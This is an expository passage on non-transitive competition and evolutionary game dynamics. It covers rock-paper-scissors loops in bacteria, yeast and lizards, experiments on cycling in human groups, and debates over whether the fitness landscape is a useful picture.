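In some of the cases in that analysis, growth in isolation predicts the outcome, while in others interactions cancel or reverse the difference in growth. Tarnita and Traulsen's objection that types often differ in growth before they interact therefore applies more to some of these systems than to others.

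### Bacteria that form a loop

Biologists at Stanford and Yale published the best-known experiment on a bacterial loop in 2002. One strain of *E. coli* produced a toxin, a second was sensitive to it and a third was resistant. Producers kill sensitive cells. Resistant cells outgrow producers because making the toxin slows growth. Sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones because the change that blocks the toxin also reduces the uptake of nutrients.

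The team grew all three strains together in shaken flasks, on undisturbed plates, and on plates whose bacteria they mixed at each daily transfer. After a week, or about 66 generations, all three strains were still common on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, the sensitive strain fell below the detection limit, then the producers did, and only resistant cells remained.

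The order of these losses fits a loop in which one strain disappears and the strain it was suppressing then takes over. Chance alone can't explain the losses, because the number of generations chance needs to remove a strain is proportional to the population size, and a flask contains far more than 66 cells. But no flask completed a cycle, so the flasks provide no evidence of cycling under the well-mixed conditions that the replicator equation assumes.

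On the undisturbed plates, each strain grew in patches, and photographs showed resistant patches advancing into producers and producers advancing into sensitive cells. Producers could kill only the sensitive cells near them, so the sensitive strain survived elsewhere. Diversity therefore depended on both the loop and the spatial separation, since two strains died out despite the same loop when the team mixed the plates.

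Spatial structure isn't always enough to maintain coexistence. Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, objected that a week is too short to demonstrate lasting coexistence, and built a loop of three strains in which they could measure how strongly each beat the next. Each strain (Red, Green and Blue) made a different toxin and was immune to its own and to one other. In paired contests on plates, Red eliminated Green in under five days, Green eliminated Blue by day 6, and Blue eliminated Red in seven days.

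When all three strains grew together, Blue usually took over. This could have been because Blue had the weakest toxin or because it killed Red, the strongest strain. To separate these explanations, Liao and colleagues swapped immunity genes to reverse the loop, so that Green killed Red instead. Blue still won. A weak strain barely harms its victim, so the victim can spread and eliminate the third strain, which is the weak strain's only enemy. The weak strain can then slowly displace its victim.

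The equilibrium of the replicator equation would have been a poor predictor of the results here. In a zero-sum game where three strategies beat each other in a loop, each strategy's equilibrium share is proportional to the margin by which one of the other two beats the other. If the toxins' strengths were such margins, Blue would be most common at equilibrium in the original loop and Green in the reversed one.

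All three strains did coexist for 30 days on one plate, where a small patch of Green survived Red's first attack. Liao and colleagues ran most of their conditions only once each, so the experiment can't show how likely this is. In their simulations, the result depended on the strength of the middle toxin and on the starting pattern. Coexistence was much more likely when the strains started in three separate clusters. The strongest strain won only when it started in the centre of concentric rings, separated from the strain that beats it.

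### Yeast that lose to their ancestors

A loop can also form over time if each new type beats the one before but a later type loses to a distant ancestor. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found this in a population that had evolved for 1,000 generations. They had frozen samples along the way, so they could test descendants directly against their ancestors.

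Yeast from generation 335 were 3.8% fitter than the ancestor, and yeast from generation 1,000 were 1.2% fitter than those from generation 335. But yeast from generation 1,000 lost to the ancestor unless they started above a certain share of the population, whereas they would have been 5% fitter than the ancestor if the two advantages had added up.

The cause was a virus that lives in yeast cells and passes to their offspring. It makes a toxin that kills other yeast, and also makes its host immune. The ancestor had both. By generation 335 the lineage had lost the toxin but was still immune, so the ancestor couldn't harm it. By generation 1,000 it had lost the immunity too. This did no harm at the time, since no yeast in the population was making the toxin any more, but it left the lineage defenceless against the ancestor. The outcome depends on the starting shares because more ancestors release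 more toxin.

When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the ancestor, the latest yeast were 4.3% fitter than the ancestor at every starting frequency, so the yeast's own genes had improved as expected. The toxin disappeared because viruses compete with one another inside each cell, where variants that no longer make the toxin have an advantage. By generation 1,000, about half of 142 related populations had lost some or all of their ability to kill, and about a tenth had also lost immunity. These populations could have similar loops, but only one lineage was tested with the full set of contests.

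An earlier study of yeast had reported the same kind of reversal, but Buskirk and colleagues suspect that it compared lineages that lived side by side rather than ancestors with their descendants. In *Failure to progress*, Greig and Ono (2021) describe the new result as confirmation that natural selection can reduce fitness. That is true of fitness measured against the ancestor, but each new type was fitter than the one it replaced.

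Reversals are probably not typical. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, short-term fitness largely predicted which strains did well in the long run, and most evolved strains did better than their ancestors. But the researchers measured this improvement by having each strain compete with the same wine yeast. A descendant can do better than its ancestor against a third strain and still lose to the ancestor, so this method would miss a loop like the one above.

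### Lizards with three colours

In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described the most famous loop in the wild, among male side-blotched lizards. Males with orange throats are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Yellow males look like females and mate secretly in orange males' territories. Blue males guard their mates, which works against yellow males but not against orange ones.

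Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, re-estimated the payoffs from annual censuses in California. They had records of a natural population from 1990 to 2013 and of three others they had started in 1999 with lizards bred in the laboratory. In each of the three, a different colour variant was initially the most common, with a share of 44% to 56%. Because the four populations began with different mixes but had the same weather, the researchers could separate the effects of the mix from those of the weather.

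They looked for the payoff matrix that best explained the changes from year to year, assuming separate generations and random errors of the size expected in a small sample. Yellow was the best reply to orange, blue to yellow and orange to blue, so the best replies formed a loop. But each colour was also the worst reply to itself. Earlier estimates, which counted only the offspring that males sired, had ranked each colour second as a reply to itself, ahead of the colour it beats. The new measure also includes survival to adulthood, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that the offspring of males with a common colour survive less well or that females prefer males with a rare colour.

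In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, when nearly everyone plays rock, paper spreads and scissors declines. With the new lizard payoffs, both rare colours spread, whichever colour is common. So any two colours could coexist without the third, and no trajectory leads from one corner of the simplex to the next. In constant conditions the population would spiral to about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. Even if it started near a corner, it would come within sampling error of that mix in five to eight years.

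Yet the real populations oscillate every four to five years. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to summer heat and population density, which change the payoffs so much that in many years the equilibrium lies on an edge of the simplex. The populations therefore keep evolving toward a shifting equilibrium. Shared weather also explains why the four populations became synchronized within ten generations. Elsewhere in the species' range, a model that used local temperatures predicted the frequencies of all three colour variants, though it was least accurate for yellow.

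The study can't test the replicator equation, because its estimates assume that the equation holds. The researchers fitted the full model's roughly 25 free parameters to some 65 yearly changes. A version with sexual inheritance gave similar payoffs, so the payoff estimates are less likely to depend on the simplified genetics. There is good evidence that rare colours have an advantage, but weaker evidence that the loop would produce lasting oscillations without the effects of weather.

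### People in continuous time

With human subjects, researchers can set the payoffs themselves. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, had students play in groups of eight, each against the average of the other seven. The strategies had neutral names, and a coloured map on the screen showed the current payoff of every possible mixture.

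All the games had the same Nash equilibrium, with 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. In the stable game, the three wins were worth 60, 60 and 30 more than a tie, and the three losses 12, 12 and 6 less. In the unstable game, the two sets of numbers were swapped. The stable game should converge and the unstable game spiral outward, according to Zeeman's determinant test. Under the replicator equation, a small disturbance near the equilibrium shrinks to 9% of its size with each cycle around it in the stable game, and grows 11-fold in the unstable game. A third game was the unstable one with the order of which strategy beats which reversed.

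The students could choose strategies in four ways. In continuous play they could choose a new mixture at any moment. It took effect either at once or gradually, in which case going from one pure strategy to another took ten seconds. In discrete play everyone chose at the same time every nine seconds, with mixtures allowed in one version and only pure strategies in the other. Six groups played under each combination of conditions in the experiment.

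To count cycles, the researchers drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the simplex, which they called a tripwire. If a group crosses it F times in the predicted direction and B times in the other, the cycle rotation index is

(F − B)/(F + B).

It equals 1 if every crossing is in the predicted direction and is around 0 if there is no consistent rotation. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, found two mistakes in the counting program. The program used the midpoint of each step instead of the point where the step crossed the line, and it left out steps that began or ended exactly on the line. The table gives the corrected values.

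| Type of play | Stable game | Unstable game |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, gradual change | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Continuous, instant change | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Discrete, mixtures allowed | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Discrete, pure strategies only | 0.13 | 0.79 |

All these values differ significantly from zero except the two for discrete play of the stable game. In the unstable game with gradual change, groups made about eight turns per three-minute period and almost never crossed the line backwards. They turned the other way when the loop was reversed.

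In the stable game, the swings were smaller than in the unstable game and usually shrank with practice, but they didn't die out as predicted. Groups stayed about 0.1 from the equilibrium on average, measured as a straight-line distance between the lists of shares. Two turns around the equilibrium should have reduced a disturbance to less than 1% of its size, yet with gradual change the groups kept circling about nine times per period. Cason and colleagues suggest that people moved in steps large enough to overshoot. Group size probably matters too, because one person in a group of eight who switches from pure rock to pure paper creates a new disturbance, shifting both shares by 12.5 percentage points.

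Average play in the unstable game also departed from the Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium has equal shares of rock and paper, but the groups played paper 28% to 34% of the time and rock 21% to 25%. When the loop ran the other way, they played rock more than paper. The average over one lap of the Shapley triangle predicts both results, with 31% for the more common strategy and 24% for the other.

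*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, made the two predictions easier to tell apart by adding a fourth strategy, Dumb, which makes up half of the Nash equilibrium but has no share on the Shapley triangle. People used Dumb less in the unstable game with high stakes than in the other conditions, but still far more than the triangle predicts. Higher stakes should make people choose the best reply more reliably, which moves play away from an unstable equilibrium. The result doesn't rule out the replicator equation. In that equation, raising all payoffs by the same factor makes the population follow the same path faster, so an outward spiral gets farther in a session of limited length.

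### Did the measure miss cycles in discrete play?

Cason and colleagues concluded that cycles were weak or absent when people played the stable game in discrete time. Wang, Zhu and Xu disagreed, because a tripwire that starts at the Nash equilibrium can miss cycles around another point. When they moved its starting point to 22% rock and 40% paper, groups restricted to pure strategies crossed it 4.1 times per period in the predicted direction and 3.3 times in the other. The index was only 0.14, but significantly above zero (p = 0.028). For groups that could use mixtures, a smaller move gave an index of 0.41 (p = 0.035).

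They were right that the tripwire should start near the centre of the actual motion. But they searched the whole simplex for suitable positions, and a search over many positions will find some with low p-values by chance. They note that their two points are close to the groups' average play, but in the groups with pure strategies that average was 25% rock and 32% paper. On this evidence alone, cycles in the stable discrete game are possible but not established.

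Better evidence comes from separate experiments with longer sessions. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), 360 students in 60 groups of six played 300 rounds each. A computer paired them at random in every round, and afterwards each player learned only their own move, their opponent's move and their own earnings. A loss always earned 1 less than a tie, while a win earned 0.1, 1, 3, 8 or 99 more than a tie, depending on the group.

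The researchers measured the angle by which each group's composition turned around the even mix from one round to the next. On average, groups completed between 0.018 and 0.031 turns per round, or one turn every 32 to 56 rounds. The rotation was in the predicted direction and statistically significant for all five payoffs, including those for which the even mix is an ESS. It was slightly faster in the second half of the session than in the first, so it didn't fade with experience.

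A group can cycle without any individual doing so. Over the whole session, students chose the three strategies about equally often, and at all but the lowest payoff they were about as likely to switch in one direction as in the other. The cycling depended on how they responded to the last result. Winners tended to repeat their choice, while losers, except at the lowest payoff, most often switched to the strategy that would have beaten their opponent, for example from rock to scissors after losing to paper.

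A simplified version shows how such responses make a population rotate. Suppose that every loser switches in this way and everyone else repeats their choice. With x_1, x_2 and x_3 as the shares of rock, paper and scissors, paper gains the scissors players who lost to rock and loses the paper players who lost to scissors. In one round its share therefore changes by

x_1 x_3 − x_2 x_3 = x_3(x_1 − x_2).

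So each strategy spreads when it is less common than the one it beats, which for paper is rock. In a large population, a small deviation from the even mix would rotate by 30 degrees and shrink to 58% of its size each round, so it would soon disappear. In a group of six, random pairing keeps producing new deviations, which all rotate in the same direction.

Wang, Xu and Zhou put the students' actual response rates into a model of this kind. Without further adjustment, the model predicted between 0.017 and 0.035 turns per round, close to the rate they had measured. A model in which each person's choice depended only on their own previous choice predicted almost no rotation.

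### How far from equilibrium do groups stay?

Payoffs might also affect how far a group is from an even split among the three strategies. Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015) measured this distance, rather than rotation, in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. Their 360 students played 100 rounds in groups of 12, each against all 11 others, and a win gained 0.1, 1 or 3 compared with a loss of 1. The distance was the number of players who would have to change their choice for each strategy to have four players. If everyone chose at random with equal probabilities, the average distance in a session would be about 1.9, and 95% of sessions would fall between 1.70 and 2.11.

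When a win gained only 0.1, which made the even mix unstable, nine of the ten sessions were above this range. With the larger gains, 19 of 20 sessions were inside it and one was below. The difference remained when the researchers used only the last 50 rounds, or only the rounds after a group had first reached the even mix, so slow learning doesn't explain it.

The results for the two larger gains are harder to interpret. A gain of 3 should pull the group toward the even mix, while a gain of 1 should leave it circling, but the researchers found no difference between them. Both results look like random choice, and the distances alone can't show whether selection held the groups near the even mix or the students mixed their choices from the start. However, groups that learned the average payoff after each round showed signs of rotation for all three payoffs. More of their members chose paper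 after a round in which many had chosen rock, and so on around the loop.

The payoffs thus seem to affect the size of the swings more than their speed. Cason and colleagues also found larger swings in the unstable game but no significant difference in frequency. One would expect similar frequencies from the replicator equation too, since it gives their two games exactly the same period near the equilibrium.

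### Did people follow the replicator equation?

The games of Wang, Xu and Zhou are a better test of speed because their payoffs differ so much. Near the even mix, the speed of rotation under the replicator equation is proportional to w + l. This sum ranges from 1.1 to 100 in these games, so the groups with the largest payoff should have turned 91 times as fast as those with the smallest. Even if students judged a payoff relative to what they could expect to earn in their own game, the speed should have nearly doubled. The observed speed was 0.031 turns per round with the smallest payoff and 0.018 with the largest, and the researchers found no significant relation between payoff and speed.

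The students' individual choices also conflict with the imitation rule behind the replicator equation. Under that rule, a rock player who loses to paper would sometimes switch to paper. The students could have done this, since they saw their opponent's choice and who had won. Yet for every payoff except the lowest, losers switched more often to scissors, which beats paper. Under both rules the population rotates from rock to paper to scissors, so the rotation alone doesn't show which rule the students followed.

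Pure imitation also cannot explain why small groups kept using all three strategies. If the estimate for larger populations holds for a population of 12 imitators, chance alone would remove a strategy after about seven generations on average when w = l. People, unlike imitators, can return to a strategy that nobody chose in the last round.

Several other rules fit about equally well. Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, explained the rotation of twelve groups of six with a noisy best-response rule, under which people usually choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff but sometimes choose another. That rule assumes that players know what the whole group is doing. But players in the twelve-group experiment described in *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?* (2012) saw only the result of their own match, which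 makes the win-or-lose responses more plausible. Hoffman and colleagues reproduced their main result with reinforcement learning, in which people keep making choices that have given high payoffs.

Cason and colleagues also favour a noisy best response. In the unstable game, the replicator equation predicts swings all the way to the edge and exact best responses predict the Shapley triangle, but the students' swings were smaller than either. Noise can explain this, but its strength is a free parameter. Random switching would also keep the replicator equation's swings away from the edge, as mutation does, and the experiment didn't compare this noisy replicator rule with the noisy best response. The experiment's screen favoured best responses anyway, because it showed the payoff to every mixture but not what any other individual was doing.

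In bacteria and yeast, a cell's offspring inherit its type, and the difference between two types' growth rates is by definition the rate at which the log of the ratio of their numbers changes. The replicator equation therefore holds almost automatically if payoffs can depend on the shares in any way. Experiments can test whether a fixed payoff matrix describes those payoffs, which requires the payoff difference between two strains to change linearly with their shares. Competitions at four starting frequencies are enough to detect strong curvature, and competitions among three or more strains would show whether payoffs measured in pairs still hold when all the strains grow together.

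## Is the fitness landscape still a useful picture?

In most of the experiments just described, a type's fitness depended on how common it was. Yet biologists often picture selection as a climb across a landscape of hills and valleys. Dietrich and Skipper report in *A Shifting Terrain* (2015) that almost every major textbook on evolution since 1937 has printed a version of this landscape.

### Wright's two landscapes

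The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, in a talk for biologists who found the mathematics of population genetics hard to follow. He represented each possible combination of genes as a place on a map, with its fitness as the altitude. Wright expected many separate peaks, because genes that are harmful on their own can work well together.

Wright used the landscape to show why selection may not find the best combination. Selection takes a species up the nearest peak and keeps it there, even if other peaks are higher. In a passage quoted in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008), Wright wrote that to evolve further, a species "must not be under strict control of natural selection". His solution was to divide the species into small local groups, some of which might cross a valley by chance.

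Wright used two landscapes. In his 1932 drawing, each point is a genotype, so a population is a cluster of points. In a letter to R. A. Fisher the year before, the axes are gene frequencies, so a single point represents a whole population and the height is its mean fitness. The historian William Provine considered the two versions mathematically incompatible, according to Discover's *Notes on Sewall Wright*. Pigliucci adds that no side-by-side arrangement of genotypes forms a continuous surface.

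A fitness landscape of types needs one fitness value per strategy. In the Hawk-Dove game, the payoffs to both strategies fall as Hawks spread, so neither has a fixed fitness. A landscape of populations always exists, because every population state has a mean payoff, but selection may lower that mean.

### Four inferences from the picture

People draw several conclusions from the landscape that depend on different conditions.

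| Inference | Games where it holds | Simplest game that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection raises average fitness | Constant fitness, partnership games | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Local improvements add up to global improvement | Games with a potential | Rock-paper-scissors |
| Populations come to rest at peaks of average fitness | Constant fitness, partnership games | Hawk-Dove |
| What survives is best in some fixed sense | Games where one strategy strictly dominates all others | Stag hunt |

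A population's mean fitness can fall on the way to its peak. In rock-paper-scissors with w = 2 and l = 1, every population that contains all three strategies ends up at the even mix, where mean fitness is highest. But in a population with 40% rock, 50% paper and 10% scissors, mean fitness is 0.29 and falling at a rate of 0.011 per unit time.

In a game with a potential, strategies' advantages over their rivals add up to a single quantity, the potential, which can rise while everyone's payoff falls, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In rock-paper-scissors, these advantages don't add up to such a quantity, because switching from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock brings an advantage at every step but ends where it began.

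In the Hawk-Dove game, the population settles at half Hawks, although the mean payoff is highest when there are no Hawks. In rock-paper-scissors with w = l, the population keeps cycling.

In the stag hunt, which strategy survives depends on the starting state, and hare hunting can win out even though everyone would earn more by hunting stag. If one strategy strictly dominates, it survives regardless of the starting state, but it is "best" only in the sense that it earns more than its rivals in every population.

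### The critics' case

Nowak and Sigmund (2004), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Biological Games*, object that the fitness landscape leaves out half of evolution, because a population changes the landscape as it adapts. For example, a tree benefits from being taller than its neighbours but loses that benefit once they are equally tall. Optimisation theory suits a fixed landscape, but they argue that game theory is the right tool when each adaptation changes the conditions for the next.

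Lechon-Alonso and colleagues claim more broadly that evolution is not, in general, optimisation. Optimisation implies constant improvement and movement toward a local optimum, and selection in a game need not produce either. They add that a fitness function may be useless even when one exists, for example if it is very rugged, if the environment changes it quickly or if chance dominates.

In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that includes every strategy, almost every path returns close to its starting state. No continuous height, whether mean fitness or something else, can therefore keep rising along these paths when they start away from rest points. Once a population had gained height, it could not return close to its starting state, because all states near the start have nearly the same height as the start.

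The proof doesn't extend to every game without a potential. Rock-paper-scissors with w > l has no potential, yet the product of the shares rises as the population approaches the even mix. Without a potential, selection may still climb a surface, but not by the steepest route in the Shahshahani metric.

### Surfaces that move, and surfaces that don't need to

One response to the critics is to let the surface move. Wright's 1932 figure already included a panel in which environmental change made the peaks rise and fall, and biologists now call such a surface a seascape. A seascape can help with prediction if the cause of the movement is external and measurable. In the side-blotched lizards, for example, summer heat shifts the mix of colours that selection favours.

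In a game, the fitness surface changes as the population changes. If payoffs stay at their values in state x, a new mix y earns y'Ax, which is linear in y. The surface is then like a flat board over the simplex, tilted so that the corner of the currently best strategy is highest. In rock-paper-scissors with 60% rock, the paper corner is highest, and as paper spreads, the board tilts until the scissors corner is highest. Calculating the tilt requires the payoff matrix and the current shares, but the replicator equation already determines the population's path from these. This changing surface, or seascape, therefore helps readers picture the dynamics but adds no predictions. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues likewise describe it as an intuition for a single instant.

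A fixed landscape can still be a good approximation over short periods or under constant laboratory conditions, as Drossel argues in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* (2001). Constant conditions don't remove frequency dependence, but in the flask experiment with bacteria the same strain was usually fitter whatever the strains' proportions, so a fixed ranking would often have predicted the winner.

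A fixed landscape is also possible when only one trait evolves. *Fluctuation Domains in Adaptive Evolution* (Boettiger, Dushoff and Weitz, 2010) models a population in which everyone has the same trait value x, and a mutant with a slightly different value either dies out or takes over. The slope of mutant fitness at x gives the direction of selection there. Adding up these slopes as x changes produces a landscape that stays fixed, even though each mutant's fitness depends on the residents. As with integrating the payoff gap in a two-strategy game, this works because there is only one route between two points on a line.

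This landscape predicts the direction of change and also whether chance differences between populations with the same starting trait will grow or shrink. They grow where the landscape curves upward, as in a valley, and shrink where it curves downward, as at a peak. Boettiger and colleagues simulated competition for a resource at least 100,000 times from each of three starting points. Populations that started far from the peak drifted apart at first and came together again as they approached it. Populations can temporarily split into two clusters on a landscape with only one peak, which a list of equilibria would not reveal.

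### Separating the climb from the circulation

With several strategies or genes, one can look for a height that never falls along any path the population takes, even if that path isn't the steepest. Xu, Wang and Jiao (2018), in *Landscape construction in non-gradient dynamics*, call this a generalised landscape. It lets us split the motion into a part that climbs and a part that circulates at constant height.

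In rock-paper-scissors with w = 2 and l = 1, the product of the shares can serve as the height. As explained earlier, this game is the sum of a partnership game and a zero-sum loop. For a population with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, the two parts contribute these rates of change:

| Source of change | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership part | −0.048 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
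| Loop part | 0 | 0.120 | −0.120 |
| Total | −0.048 | 0.144 | −0.096 |

The partnership part makes the shares more equal, which raises the product. The loop part replaces scissors with paper, but because the two are equally common, this exchange contributes nothing to the product's rate of change. The landscape's height depends only on the shares, and the payoffs imply that it always rises, so we can predict that every mixed population will reach the even mix without having to calculate its path.

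Xu and colleagues construct landscapes for a genetic model with two genes, each with two variants (A or a, and B or b). Selection and recombination act together, and the dynamics don't follow the gradient of any surface. If AB is the fittest combination, ab the least fit, and Ab and aB equally fit in between, the frequency of A never falls, so it can serve as the landscape's height. This landscape can be used to show that AB takes over at any rate of recombination.

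If Ab and aB are less fit than both of the others, either AB or ab can take over, depending on the starting state. Xu and colleagues found no formula for a landscape in this case, so they built one numerically:

1. Follow the path from a state until it reaches its final state.
2. Measure the length of that path.
3. Give the starting state a height equal to minus this length, with an adjustment so that heights match at the boundary between the two outcomes.

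The height rises along every path because less and less of the path remains. But we have to calculate the whole path before we can assign a height to its starting point, so this landscape only redescribes a path we already know. The same method would work in almost any model where populations settle down, so we learn nothing particular about selection from being able to construct the surface.

Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that generalised landscapes aren't unique, and that a model without chance can't determine which of two peaks is more stable. Landscape-and-flux methods address this problem by adding random disturbances. The landscape is then defined as −log P, where P is the long-run probability of finding the population in a given state, so likely states are valleys. If movements between any two states balance in the long run, the slope of this landscape and the assumed noise account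 for all the motion. Otherwise there is also a net flow of probability, called the flux. It can only circulate, because total probability stays constant.

*Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory* (Xu and Wang, 2017) applies the method to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and Tit For Tat players. The model subtracts a small amount from Tit For Tat's payoff because its rule is more complicated, and any strategy can mutate into any other. With a deduction of 0.1, the landscape has one basin, which represents peace. With a deduction of 0.2, it has a ring-shaped valley, and the flux drives the population around the ring as defection, Tit For Tat and unconditional cooperation spread in turn. With larger deductions, defection becomes the only stable outcome.

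The method predicts how much time the population spends in different states and how easily chance moves it from one basin to another, which the replicator equation cannot do. However, obtaining the landscape requires solving the model that includes chance, and the result depends on the assumed form of the noise. For a cycle, the bottom of the ring becomes level as the noise becomes very small, so the landscape shows only where the cycle is, and the flux accounts for all the movement along it.

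### Similar competitors

Cebra and Strang (2024) offer a better defence of the landscape in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, arguing that selection can create the conditions that make it accurate. They observe that real competition is mostly hierarchical, although arbitrary margins would usually include loops. They attribute this to selection making competitors similar, since competition among similar competitors is nearly additive.

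Suppose each competitor has a list of traits x, and f(x, y) = −f(y, x) is the margin by which x beats y. If f is smooth, then for competitors close to some point z,

f(x, y) ≈ r(x) − r(y) + (x − z)'H(y − z),

where r is a rating and H is a matrix with h_ij = −h_ji. The ratings alone would give additive competition, so only the last term can create loops. That term is a product of two deviations from z, while differences in rating are usually proportional to a single deviation. If all the competitors become ten times as similar, the rating differences shrink about tenfold and the loop term a hundredfold. With only one trait, H is zero and loops can come only from even smaller terms.

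Cebra and Strang prove that the probability that a group of competitors has a ranking approaches one as the population concentrates around z. The theorem requires that f is smooth, that the rating has a nonzero slope at z, and that who competes with whom does not depend on their traits. As in the earlier test for a ranking, it is enough to consider triples. The three margins in a triple can be split into a part given by ratings and a loop part. If the loop part's sum of squares is at most a third of the total for the margins, the three competitors cannot beat each other in a loop.

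Rock-paper-scissors with w = l = 1 shows why the rating's slope matters. A player's traits here are the probabilities of choosing each strategy. Among players who nearly always choose rock, those who play more paper and less scissors tend to win, so these players can be ranked. But if three players each choose a different favourite strategy 40% of the time and the other two 30% of the time each, they beat one another in a loop by a margin of 0.01. Making the players more similar shrinks the margin but never removes the loop, because the rating is flat at the even mix.

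Selection often concentrates a population at such a flat point. Cebra and Strang analyse normally distributed traits under a continuous version of the replicator equation, with a quadratic f. If r curves downward in every direction and there is no mutation, the variance of the traits eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while their mean approaches a point where the slope is zero. If r curves upward in some direction, the variance grows without limit.

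Whether loops survive depends on how fast the loop term shrinks compared with the rating differences. The slope at the mean shrinks as 1/t and the typical distance between competitors as 1/√t, so the rating differences due to the slope shrink as 1/t^1.5. The loop term and the differences due to the rating's curvature shrink more slowly, as 1/t, so they eventually dominate, and the ratio between them approaches a constant.

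For example, suppose there are two traits, the rating is −a/2 times the squared distance from its peak, and the loop term is a disc game with strength c. The mean square of the loop term then approaches c²/a² times the mean square of the rating differences. If c = a, the two are equal however similar the competitors become. Mutation preserves some variety, but its overall strength doesn't affect the ratio, so less mutation makes the population more uniform without making it more hierarchical.

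Hierarchy emerges more reliably at the edge of the trait range, where selection favours more extreme traits than the population can reach. In simulations by Cebra and Strang, the trait was the probability of choosing one of two actions, and the margin was a strategy's chance of taking over from another in a finite population, minus one half. The share of competition due to loops fell quickly to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selection pushes everyone toward pure defection, and fell to about 1% in the stag hunt. In Chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove, the share rose at first and then fell to about 10%, but it stayed near 40% when mutations were ten times as large. The margins in Chicken change abruptly near one end of the range, so the theorem's smoothness assumption fits poorly there.

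Cebra and Strang acknowledge that their mechanism can't explain hierarchy among dissimilar competitors. It therefore doesn't apply to a population of pure rock, paper and scissors players, or to the toxin-producing, sensitive and resistant bacteria. Even in Go, which people usually consider highly transitive, some programs beat superhuman programs but lose to amateurs.

Improvements need not add up over time, even when the current competitors have a clear ranking. Suppose the competitors in a disc game form a small, normally distributed cluster at a distance R from the centre, with standard deviation σ in each direction. The rating has no curvature here, so without mutation the cluster keeps its size, and its mean circles the centre once every 2π/σ² units of time. If R is ten times σ, the mean square of the loop term is 1% of that of the rating differences. The competitors are therefore almost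 perfectly ranked at every moment, and selection favours those at the top. But the traits that make a competitor strong make it weak half a turn later, and after a full turn the population is back where it started. A fitness landscape would describe a short stretch of this path well, but over a full turn it would wrongly imply progress.
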